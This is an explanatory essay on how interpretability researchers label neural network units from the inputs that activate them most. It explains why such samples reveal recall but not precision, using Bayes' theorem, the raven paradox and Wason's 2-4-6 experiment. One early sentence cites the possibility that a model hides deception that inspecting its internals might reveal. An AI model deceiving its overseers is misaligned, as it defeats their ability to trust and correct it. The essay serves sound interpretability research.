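# Selection Effects in Labelling Neural Network Units from the Inputs That Activate Them

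## How units are labelled and where selection enters

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. These layers produce a great many intermediate numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of such networks, try to work out what individual numbers stand for. They usually collect the inputs for which a number is largest and look for what those inputs have in common. If the five passages that produce the highest values all contain a bibliographic reference, researchers label the number "citations".

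Labelling a unit from the inputs that activate it is quick and often informative. But the researcher chooses those inputs by the unit's activation, which is also the quantity under study, so the sample can mislead. Statisticians call it a selection effect when the way cases enter a sample affects what the sample appears to show.

### Units and activations

A unit is any single number that a network computes from its input, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. The most familiar kind of unit is the neuron. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) describe a toy neuron that receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the previous layer. The neuron multiplies each by a weight fixed during training (0.34, −0.02 and 1.01) and adds the products, which gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. It then applies an activation function, in this case ReLU, which leaves positive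 sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A second neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a sum of about −3.02 from the same inputs, so its activation is 0.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A neuron has a separate activation at each token, which depends on that token and the text before it. A passage of 64 tokens therefore yields 64 activations per neuron, and researchers normally rank passages by the highest activation in each.

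This arithmetic doesn't show what a neuron is for, so researchers want labels, which are short descriptions of what a unit responds to. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) set the template for producing labels in bulk. It used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. The motive, according to OpenAI's summary of the paper, was that a model's outputs may not reveal whether it uses biased rules of thumb or engages in deception, but looking inside the model might.

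The number of units makes labelling them by hand impractical. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 of these neurons each, or 307,200 in all. At five minutes per neuron, one person working full time would need about thirteen years. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model by present standards, has 458,752 neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all of them by machine for roughly $0.046 each, or about $21,000 in total.

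### One labelling run

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen et al., 2023) describes the OpenAI procedure in enough detail to follow a single neuron through it.

The run starts with a corpus, a large collection of text. Bills and colleagues took 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from GPT-2 XL's training data, fed them through the model and recorded the neuron's activation at every token, which gave 3.84 million values. They then sorted the excerpts by their highest activation and kept the top five, or one in every 12,000. These are the neuron's top-activating examples.

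GPT-4 received the five excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces one example, in which GPT-4 described neuron 131 in layer 5 as responding to citations. One excerpt that activates this neuron ends in a reference to the *Testament of Moses*.

Scoring comes next. A language model in the role of simulator reads the label, without the real activations, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token of some further excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted values *s* and the real values *a*:

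r = cov(s, a) / (sd(s) · sd(a))

Here cov is the covariance, a measure of how much the predicted and real values rise and fall together, and sd is the standard deviation. A score of 1 means the predictions track the real values perfectly up to a change of scale, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

The score can separate good labels from bad ones written from the same examples. Choi and colleagues show five candidate labels for neuron 8883 in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A model wrote them from the neuron's top-activating examples, which mixed legal boilerplate, Russian, Italian and software bug reports. A label about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, one about the capital letters "A" and "B" scored 0.28, and one listing word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

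Most of the labels from 2023 scored poorly on this measure. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, and described such labels as accounting for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". This description does not cover what the neuron does at lower activation values.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Many neurons resist a short label because they are polysemantic: they respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their remedy was to change the unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few ingredients out of a long list. If **x** is the list of neuron activations in a layer, the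 autoencoder approximates it as

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is a fixed direction (a particular mixture of neurons) and each *f* is the amount of that direction present. Training penalises both errors in the approximation and large totals of *f*, so most of the amounts are zero on any given token. Researchers call each ingredient a feature and treat its amount *f* as an activation like any other. Bricken and colleagues rewrote a layer of 512 neurons with lists of between 512 and 131,072 features, which makes the labelling job larger still.

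Researchers have since regained interest in neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons are readable as they are. Researchers now label neurons and autoencoder features in much the same way.

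The strongest activations are still the main evidence for labels, even in methods that seem not to use them. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write a label for a feature directly from its direction **d**, without example texts. But the model needs thousands of labelled features for training, and their labels come from Neuronpedia, a public website where labels are based on top-activating examples.

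Meng and colleagues checked those labels by inspecting 200 random features from one autoencoder. They found no coherent pattern in the top-activating examples of 155 features. They judged the existing label accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the 200 features had both a readable pattern and an accurate label. Inspecting these examples cannot establish whether the 155 features lack a single meaning or have one that does not appear in their top-activating examples.

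The project used a language model as a judge to filter its features. For each feature, the judge received up to twelve excerpts, ranked by their highest activation, with the peak token in double brackets. It was instructed to treat that token as "the primary evidence", tokens that reach at least 60% of the excerpt's peak as "supporting evidence", and the rest as context. A feature entered the training set only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both the consistency of its pattern and the specificity of its label, and matched the label to at least seven-eighths of the excerpts. On 1,000 held-out features that had passed the same filter, the best version of the trained model agreed with the Neuronpedia label 52.3% of the time. Meng and colleagues point out that this measures agreement with labels inferred from examples, not correctness.

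### What counts as active

A sentence such as "this unit is active on citations" has no fixed meaning until someone states a threshold, and the literature uses several.

The most inclusive rule treats a unit as active whenever its activation is above zero. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule to test whether a neuron is active on all and only the texts that its label describes. The rule is especially suited to the features of Bricken and colleagues, because ReLU makes exact zeros common.

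Labelling pipelines usually keep the top *k* examples instead of applying a fixed threshold. Bills and colleagues kept five, and Choi and colleagues show the labelling model between 10 and 20. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a looser variant, which stores a feature's 1,000 highest activations and draws 15 of them at random. Under a top-*k* rule, the cutoff is the *k*th highest activation, so it tends to rise as the corpus grows, and even a unit that activates only weakly still supplies *k* examples.

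Percentile rules select a fixed share of the data. In the work on image networks that Feucht and Bau summarise, an image region counts as active when the unit's activation there is in its top 1%. Lee and colleagues tried marking, for the labelling model, only the tokens with activations at or above the 90% quantile.

The 60% rule in *SAEVerbalizer* belongs to a different family, which compares each activation with a maximum. This rule uses the excerpt's own maximum, so every excerpt with a positive peak contains at least one marked token, even if that peak is far below the unit's highest recorded activation.

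Each neuron's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the product of two sums, so it can be well below zero as well as above it. Choi and colleagues therefore collect separate examples for each sign. For one neuron, the excerpts with the most positive activations mention the east, and those with the most negative activations describe places in the Pacific Northwest. Other pipelines discard the negative values. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, sets them to 0 before the labelling model receives them.

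To illustrate the differences, suppose a unit's activations at ten tokens are 9, 8, 6, 4, 1, 0.2, 0, 0, −0.1 and −7.

| Rule for "active" | Values that qualify |
|---|---|
| Above zero | 9, 8, 6, 4, 1, 0.2 |
| Top two | 9, 8 |
| Top 10% | 9 |
| At least 60% of the maximum | 9, 8, 6 |
| Further than 5 from zero, either sign | 9, 8, 6, −7 |

The same label for the same unit could fit every active token under one rule and half of them under another.

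### Four points of selection

The choice of threshold is only part of the story, because a labelling run selects its material at four separate points.

Selection first enters through the choice of corpus, because a unit's activations are observed only on the texts it contains. Choi and colleagues combined a million chatbot conversations with ten billion tokens of web text to bring out a wide range of behaviour. A typical feature page on Neuronpedia draws on 24,576 web passages of 128 tokens, about three million tokens in total. A unit may activate more strongly on other texts than on any in the corpus. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write texts that activate a chosen direction as strongly as possible. For 30% of the autoencoder features they tested, a batch of eight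 such texts produced a higher activation than the corpus maximum. However, a language model described the features less well from those texts than from ordinary corpus passages.

Someone then chooses which examples from the corpus the labeller sees. There are decent reasons to choose those that activate the unit most strongly. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) note in *Automated Interpretability* that units tend to be active rarely. If a unit rises above zero on one token in 10,000, five random excerpts of 64 tokens will contain an active token only about 3% of the time, so the labeller will usually have nothing to describe. Bills and colleagues found that strong examples produced better labels than random ones, and according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), adding tokens with lower activations reduced their scores. Some of that advantage may come from the scoring method, since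 the project's usual score took half its excerpts from the strongest examples. Choi and colleagues, who also used only the strongest examples, say that the model behaviours they want to understand sometimes depend on lower activations, which their labels might not describe.

The examples used to score a label are chosen separately and can differ from those used to write it. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) gives the labelling model eight top contexts, then scores the label on four top contexts and four random ones. Choi and colleagues score on twenty top excerpts and five random ones, all from a part of the corpus not used for labelling. Using new text guards against a label that fits only the examples it was written from, but it doesn't widen the range of activations tested, because the top excerpts are still the ones with the highest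 activations in that text.

Finally, researchers choose which units to report on. Lee and colleagues compared the original format for presenting excerpts to GPT-4 with four simpler ones. On neurons that had scored above 0.35 in the OpenAI data, the original format scored 0.228 and the best alternative 0.225. On randomly chosen neurons, the original scored 0.121 and the best alternative 0.124. Lee and colleagues attribute the reversal to selection, since the first group consisted of neurons on which the original format had already done well. The differences are within the margin of error, so the example shows how selection can affect a comparison but is not a reliable measure of the effect.

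Choosing units by score can also make a test more demanding. Huang and colleagues audited 300 neurons sampled from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored 0.8 or more, which were the best-scoring 0.6%. Errors in those labels are hard to blame on a poor choice of neurons, but their error rate does not estimate the rate for the remaining neurons.

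## What a sample of active inputs can and cannot show

Researchers who label a unit from its top-activating examples rely on a short argument, though they seldom write it out:

1. The top-activating examples share a property C.
2. Those examples represent the unit's behaviour.
3. So the unit detects C.

Huang and colleagues read a label as the claim that a unit is active on every input that fits the label and on no others. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, look for labels that are necessary and sufficient for a unit to be active. On either reading, a label is a prediction about every input, including those that leave the unit inactive.

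A labeller can usually find a property that the top examples share easily, but the examples share many properties. Five texts that contain the phrase "don't stop" also all contain the word "stop", a negated verb and an apostrophe. The labeller has no reason, from the examples alone, to prefer one of these properties to another, and so picks whichever seems natural.

The claim that the examples represent the unit's behaviour is harder to defend, because the examples leave out every input on which the unit is inactive and usually most of the inputs on which it is active. A researcher can correct one of these omissions without correcting the other.

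### Two conditional probabilities

P(C | active) is the share of active inputs that have property C. P(active | C) is the share of inputs with property C that activate the unit. When C is the property a label describes, P(C | active) is the label's recall and P(active | C) is its precision. A label that is correct in the strict sense has a value of 1 for both. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, connects them:

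P(active | C) = P(C | active) × P(active) / P(C)

From a sample of active inputs, we can estimate P(C | active), but not P(active), the share of all inputs that activate the unit, or P(C), the share of all inputs that have the property.

Gao and colleagues describe a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". OpenAI's automated method gives a high score to a label that covers every use of "stop", even though that label is too broad. OpenAI credits the discovery to Leo Gao, who was also the first on that project to notice that labels were too broad.

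To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 text snippets, and 10,000 of them contain "stop". Suppose also that the unit is active (above zero) on 1,000 of those 10,000 snippets and on no others in the corpus.

| | Active | Inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "stop" | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Does not contain "stop" | 0 | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

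The label "stop" has 100% recall (1,000/1,000) and 10% precision (1,000/10,000). Bayes' theorem gives the same precision: 1 × 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1.

A researcher will find "stop" in every active snippet they read, whether they read 50 or all 1,000. They would find the same if the corpus contained only 1,000 snippets with "stop", which would make the label's precision 100%, or 100,000, which would make it 1%. They therefore can't tell these cases apart by reading active snippets.

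The missing quantities are sometimes easy to get. A program that has run the whole corpus through the network can count how often the unit was active, and a text search can count the snippets that contain "stop". Counting the texts that fit a label such as "sarcastic remarks" is harder, because a person or a model has to judge many texts that were not selected for their activation. Gao and colleagues found precision extremely expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the judge.

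A program can check a cruder kind of label, a short pattern of tokens, some of which may be wildcards. To build one, the program takes a text that activates the unit and finds the shortest ending that still does so. It then replaces the remaining tokens with blanks to see which matter. For one feature, the pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it was nearly always right when it predicted activity but missed almost half of the active cases.

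### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label can therefore be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source tools for labelling units, illustrated both errors in 2024 with a version of the same feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" has high recall but low precision because it includes other uses of the word, while "stop after *don't*" has high precision but low recall because it leaves out "stop" after "won't".

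Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, make the point with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary "pet" neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat. They score four labels for it. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

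| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who sees only the three active pictures can judge a label only by its recall. They can reject "dog" because one picture shows a cat, but they can't choose between "pet" and "animal" because every picture fits both. Precision alone wouldn't be enough either, since it can't separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat".

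According to Oikarinen and colleagues, a label is too narrow if it names only one meaning of a polysemantic unit. It is too broad if it omits a context that the unit requires, as when a unit that responds only to birds in flight is labelled "birds". Gao and colleagues expect overly broad labels to become a bigger problem as sparse autoencoders grow, because their features become rarer and more specific. In the invented corpus, if a feature were active on only 100 of the "stop" snippets, the label's recall would stay at 100% but its precision would fall to 1%.

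Real labels are often too broad. To measure precision in their audit of 300 high-scoring labels, Huang and colleagues asked another model to list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and use them in sentences, then checked whether the neuron's activation was above zero. Precision averaged 0.64. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday but inactive on one about Thursday. Another, supposedly for the word "most" and words of comparison, was active on "for most people" but inactive on "the most talented artist". Much as in the "stop" example, this second label names the right word but leaves out the context that matters.

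An estimate of a label's precision depends on which texts are chosen to represent the label. EleutherAI points out that a model asked to write sentences for the label "stop" might use the word in only some of its contexts. If it wrote mostly "don't stop", the label would look accurate even if the unit responded only to that phrase.

### Why the names change places

The terms "recall" and "precision" come from the evaluation of classifiers. Recall is the share of positive cases that a predictor identifies, and precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Either a unit or its label can serve as the predictor.

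Oikarinen and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activation. The ground truth is whether the unit is active, so recall is P(C | active). Other researchers treat the unit as a detector of C, so the ground truth is whether C is present and recall is P(active | C). Switching from one convention to the other swaps precision and recall. The label "stop" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, but the unit, as a detector of "stop", has a recall of 10% and a precision of 100%. Oikarinen and colleagues note that published papers use both conventions, so their definitions conflict.

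Recall is often called "sensitivity" in medicine, where it means the share of people with a disease who test positive. When a paper reports a unit's sensitivity, the unit is the test and C is the disease, so sensitivity is P(active | C), which is the precision of the label. Because the names vary, readers can compare two papers more reliably by checking which condition comes after the bar.

### Active inputs and the most active inputs

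The sample discussed so far contains active inputs of every strength. Labellers usually see only the strongest, which can make even the estimate of recall wrong.

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 snippets. The 400 strongest contain "stop" and the 600 weakest contain "wait" instead. The top 20 examples all contain "stop", so the label "stop" seems to have a recall of 100%, but its recall over all active snippets is 40%. If C means that a snippet fits the label, the top examples give an estimate of P(C | activation above some high cutoff). This equals P(C | active) only if C is as common among the weaker activations as among the stronger ones.

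Drawing at random from all the active snippets would correct this error, and the labeller would soon notice "wait". It would not help with precision, because the sample would still contain no inactive snippets.

Huang and colleagues measured recall as well as precision. For recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which each neuron was active at all, and asked a model whether that text fitted the label. Recall averaged 0.50, although GPT-4 had written the labels from examples that presumably fitted them well. The labels still carried information about their neurons, since a combined score of precision and recall fell from 0.56 to zero when Huang and colleagues paired labels with neurons at random. The recall test was also demanding, because it counted every activation above zero equally, however faint.

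EleutherAI had a model write labels for autoencoder features from either the 10, 20 or 40 strongest examples or the same number drawn at random from all active examples. A model then used each label to guess which of a set of new texts activated the feature. The active texts came from each tenth of the activation range. For GPT-2 features, labels written from the strongest examples did worse, and EleutherAI describes them as too narrow to cover the whole range. It also says this result is to be expected, because the random examples had the same mixture of strengths as the test. The experiment doesn't show that labels written from random examples describe the strongest activations any better.

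### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists have argued for decades about a similar practice, explaining an outcome by studying only the cases where it occurred. Geddes (1990) examined it in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Many scholars had looked at fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five governments tightly controlled labour, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes objected that such a study collects "only half the information needed", because it shows what the successful countries have in common but not how many slow-growing countries also repress labour.

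Geddes then scored a much wider set of developing countries on a four-point scale of labour repression, and the apparent relationship disappeared. Repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. The studies had estimated P(repression | growth) and drawn a conclusion about P(growth | repression), which is the same gap with growth in place of activation and repression in place of "stop".

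Choosing only extreme cases can also hide a relationship. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, plot an invented data set in which an outcome rises by 0.77 for each unit of its supposed cause. When they keep only the cases with an outcome of 120 or more, on a scale that runs to 200, the slope falls to 0.18, because cases with a low value of the cause reach 120 only if something else has raised their outcome. Selecting on the cause instead would leave the expected slope unchanged if the relationship is linear. Similarly, a labeller who compares activations of 8 and 9 among the top examples may find that C hardly matters to the difference, even if it matters a great deal to whether the unit is active at all.

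A label with low precision can still be relevant, as another of Geddes's examples shows. Theda Skocpol had argued that foreign threats help to cause revolutions. Geddes replied with a table of Latin American cases in which only one of eight serious defeats in war led to revolution. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, pointed out that this rate should be compared with the rate in countries that had suffered no such defeat, which on a cautious count was about one in eighteen. The difference favours Skocpol's claim if the claim is about probabilities, although Sekhon doubts that so few cases can settle the matter and agrees with Geddes that Skocpol's own selection of cases was faulty. Similarly, only 10% of "stop" snippets activate the unit, but no other snippets do, so the label "stop" is a good start that needs a further condition.

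Researchers studying a network can usually get the evidence that a sample of active inputs leaves out. They can change "don't stop" to "please stop", run the text again and read the activation within seconds, whereas scholars of revolution cannot rerun history without the foreign threat and have a limited number of countries to study.

### Double dipping

Selecting active inputs is also easy to confuse with double dipping, which Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues define in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* as using the same data to select what to analyse and to analyse it. They are concerned about noise, because any selection picks up some measurements that look right by chance. If the researcher then tests the hypothesis on those measurements, the chance pattern counts as confirmation.

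Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated this with brain scans of people who judged pictures of objects in two different tasks. They used all the data to pick the locations in one brain region whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then split the data, using half to train a simple classifier and half to test it. The classifier identified both the task and the type of object with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they picked the locations without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, still significantly better than chance. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 42% contained at least one analysis with this flaw, though Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think all of those papers were wrong in their main claims.

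Labelling from a few examples is open to the same error. Suppose a unit activates with no pattern, and a labeller considers 5,000 possible properties, each present in a fifth of all texts. The chance that a given property appears in all five top examples is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. On average, 1.6 of the 5,000 properties will appear in all five, and the labeller could report any of these as a perfect fit. Such a property would appear, on average, in only one of five new examples.

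Choosing units can have this effect, just as choosing properties can. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study that finds no overall change in the firing of a group of brain cells. The researchers then divide the cells by their initial activity, and activity appears to increase in the cells that started low. Some of those cells were low by chance, so their activity would have risen anyway.

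Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring a label on different data from that used to write it, because this avoids double dipping. But new data would not fix the problem with "stop". Every snippet in a new active sample will also contain "stop", because the label's recall really is 100%. The error is treating that recall as evidence of precision, and it would remain even with unlimited data and no noise.

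### The raven paradox

The claim that active inputs provide no evidence about a label's precision faces a serious objection. The label "stop" implies that every snippet containing "stop" activates the unit. An active snippet containing "stop" is an instance of that generalisation, and instances normally support a generalisation, so a thousand of them should provide some evidence for it.

The philosopher Carl Hempel showed in the 1940s that the ordinary idea that a general claim is supported by its instances leads to a paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all things that are not black are not ravens". A green apple is an instance of the second statement, so it seems to support the first, even though no raven was examined. In the same way, a recipe that leaves the unit inactive would support the claim that every "stop" snippet activates it.

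Several replies depend on how the observer found the object. The statistician I. J. Good imagined two worlds, each with a million birds of other kinds. One has 100 ravens, all black. The other has 1,000 black ravens and a white one. If a bird drawn at random from all the birds is a black raven, this favours the world with the white raven by about ten to one, because black ravens are about ten times as common there. If the observer draws only from the ravens, a black one slightly favours the world where all ravens are black, because its probability is 1 there and 1,000/1,001 in the other. A black raven can therefore count for or against the claim that all ravens are black, depending on how it was drawn. The philosopher Paul Horwich later made the method of drawing part of the evidence, so that picking a raven and finding it black is a different observation from picking an object and finding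 that it is a black raven.

This answers the objection about "stop". Suppose a researcher knows that 10,000 of the million snippets contain the word and that the unit is never active on the others. The broad hypothesis is that the unit is active on all 10,000, and the narrow one is that it is active on only 1,000 of them. The last column gives the probability of the observation under the broad hypothesis divided by its probability under the narrow one.

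| Where the snippet comes from | Observation | If broad | If narrow | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active snippets | It contains "stop" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Snippets with "stop" | It is active | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Inactive snippets | It lacks "stop" | 1 | 0.991 | 1.009 |
| All snippets | It is active and contains "stop" | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |

A snippet drawn from the active ones has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it supports neither hypothesis. It could not have been a counterexample to the broad hypothesis, because a counterexample is an inactive snippet with "stop". If the narrow hypothesis is true, drawing from the snippets with "stop" is by far the best test, because nine draws in ten will refute the broad one. An inactive snippet without "stop" does support the broad hypothesis, as Hempel accepted, but only slightly. Twenty draws from the inactive snippets would have only a 17% chance of turning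 up a counterexample.

The ratio in the last row is 10 because the unit is active ten times as often under the broad hypothesis. A researcher who works only from a list of top examples discards this information.

The philosopher Patrick Maher objected that replies like Good's assume known totals. People know that ravens are rarer than non-black things only from what they have observed, and Maher showed that when the calculation includes those observations as evidence, an object that is neither black nor a raven can support the claim that all ravens are black as strongly as a black raven can. The objection is weaker for a fixed corpus, where a program can count the totals, but it applies again if the label is supposed to hold for texts outside the corpus.

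Active snippets are a strong test of the reverse generalisation, that every active snippet contains "stop". They correspond to the ravens here, and an active snippet without the word would be a counterexample. (Psychologists call this kind of check a positive target test.) The corresponding claim in political science is that a cause is necessary for an outcome, and some scholars think researchers should test it only on cases where the outcome occurred. Sekhon reports no consensus on this. In *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation* (2002), Seawright argues that every case in a carefully defined population is informative. He reanalysed two well-known studies and found that sampling from all cases gave more confidence in the hypothesis. But his argument allows the overall frequency of the cause or the outcome to differ between the hypotheses being compared. That frequency is fixed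 when a program has already counted how often a unit is active. If a unit is inactive on 999 snippets in 1,000, a researcher testing the reverse generalisation learns far more from a random sample of active snippets than from a random sample of all snippets.

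## Testing a guess only where it is expected to hold

After reading some active inputs and forming a guess, a labeller must decide which inputs to check next. Psychologists have studied this kind of choice since 1960, mostly with a number puzzle in which the most natural way to check a guess cannot show that it is wrong.

### Wason's 2-4-6 experiment

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule about how three numbers relate to each other. The students had to discover the rule by writing down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set. After each one, Wason told them whether it followed the rule. He told them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, they carried on for up to 45 minutes.

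The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". The numbers 2, 4, 6 suggest narrower rules, such as "numbers that go up by two", and every triple that fits one of these also fits the real rule. A student who tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 will hear "yes" each time and grow more confident in a wrong answer.

Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule, and one never announced any. Wason counted how many of the triples each student tried were incompatible with the reasons the student had given for them, and how many were compatible. The ratio of incompatible to compatible triples averaged 1.79 for the six successful students and 0.24 for the 22 who announced a wrong rule. Fifteen of those 22 tried no incompatible triples. The successful students also tried more triples before announcing a rule (8 on average, against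 3.7), so patience may explain part of their success.

One first-year student tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5, and announced that each number is two more than the last. After hearing that this was wrong, she tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99 and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. Her next two rules were also versions of even spacing. She found the answer after 17 minutes, when she first tried an unevenly spaced triple, 1, 4, 9.

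A "no" alone doesn't refute a guess. The triple 6, 4, 2 breaks the real rule, but a student who believes the rule is "numbers that go up by two" also expects a "no". Wason pointed out that such a guess can be refuted only by a triple that doesn't fit it but still gets a "yes", such as 2, 4, 7.

### Four ways to test a label

Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem doesn't look scientific. Other psychologists described the same behaviour as confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that this description confuses checking cases where you expect the property to be present with avoiding cases likely to prove you wrong. Wason's students did the first, which Klayman and Ha call a positive test strategy, and it amounts to the second only in some situations.

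If the real rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who guessed "numbers that go up by two" could have tried 1, 3, 5, which fits the guess, and heard "no". The first-year student found a mistake in the same way when she believed that the numbers only had to be evenly spaced. She tried 12, 8, 4 because it fitted her rule, and the "no" showed her that the rule was wrong.

Klayman and Ha distinguish four tests by how the tester picks a case. In the two hypothesis tests, the tester picks a case that fits the guess or one that doesn't. In the two target tests, the tester picks a case that has the property the guess is about or one that lacks it. For a unit, the guess is the label and the property is being active, which here means having an activation above zero.

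| Test | Pick an input that | Then check whether | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive hypothesis test | fits the label | the unit is active | Label too broad |
| Negative hypothesis test | doesn't fit the label | the unit is active | Label too narrow |
| Positive target test | activates the unit | it fits the label | Label too narrow |
| Negative target test | leaves the unit inactive | it fits the label | Label too broad |

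The same label can be both too broad and too narrow, if it fits some inactive inputs and misses some active ones.

Reading the inputs that activate a unit is a positive target test, which can never reveal that a label is too broad, as the "stop" example showed. Writing new text to fit a label and checking whether the unit is active is a positive hypothesis test, as when Wason's students tried 8, 10, 12. This kind of test can never show that a label is too narrow, because the tester never tries the active inputs that the label misses.

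Each of the two positive tests therefore detects errors that the other misses. In their audit, Huang and colleagues found low precision by testing sentences written from the labels and low recall by searching for text that activated the units, without using any negative tests.

Wason's students could propose triples, but they couldn't ask for another example that conformed to the rule. If Wason had drawn one at random from all the increasing triples between 1 and 100, the chance that it went up by exactly two each time would have been about 1 in 1,700, so a single example would almost certainly have refuted the popular guess. A labeller who only reads active inputs has the opposite problem, with plenty of conforming examples but no way to propose new inputs.

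### When the property is rare

Klayman and Ha also note that the hypothesis can lie inside the target, surround it, partly overlap it, miss it entirely or coincide with it. To compare the tests, suppose that a unit is active on 1,000 of a million inputs, and consider one label for each case. The last four columns give the chance that a randomly chosen input of the kind being tested contradicts the label.

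| Label | Fits | Of these, active | Positive hypothesis test | Negative hypothesis test | Positive target test | Negative target test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the target | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0.06% | 60% | 0 |
| Surrounds the target | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.9% |
| Partly overlaps | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 0.05% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Misses entirely | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
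| Coincides | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The partly overlapping label has both faults, so any of the four tests could show that it is wrong. A positive hypothesis test contradicts it half the time. A random input outside the label contradicts it only about once in 2,000 tries, because only 500 of those 999,000 inputs activate the unit. A tester would need nearly 1,400 such inputs to have an even chance of finding one that does.

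The general argument takes a few lines of algebra. Let *t* be the share of all inputs that activate the unit and *h* the share that fit the label. Let *z⁺* be the chance that a positive hypothesis test contradicts the label, and *z⁻* the chance that a negative one does. The active inputs consist of those that fit the label and those that don't, so

t = h(1 − z⁺) + (1 − h)z⁻

If the label is about the right size, so that *h* equals *t*, this becomes

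z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − t) / t

If a unit is active on less than half of all inputs, a positive hypothesis test is therefore more likely than a negative one to contradict a wrong label that covers as many inputs as the unit is active on. For a unit active on one input in 1,000, it is 999 times as likely. Positive target tests have the same advantage over negative ones, for the same reason.

Klayman and Ha think most hypotheses outside the laboratory concern rare properties. A researcher looking for the causes of schizophrenia, which affects fewer than 1% of people, will learn more from people who have the supposed risk factors than from a random sample of those who don't. Units in a network are also usually active on a small share of inputs, so the same argument applies to them.

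But rarity alone doesn't make positive hypothesis tests safe. Wason's rule covers only about a sixth of all triples if the numbers come from a large range, yet his students' tests failed because every triple that fit their guesses also fit the rule, and so did many other triples. EleutherAI's label "stop after *don't*" is too narrow in the same way. Sentences written to fit it would never reveal the "won't" cases it misses, but a random sample of active inputs soon would.

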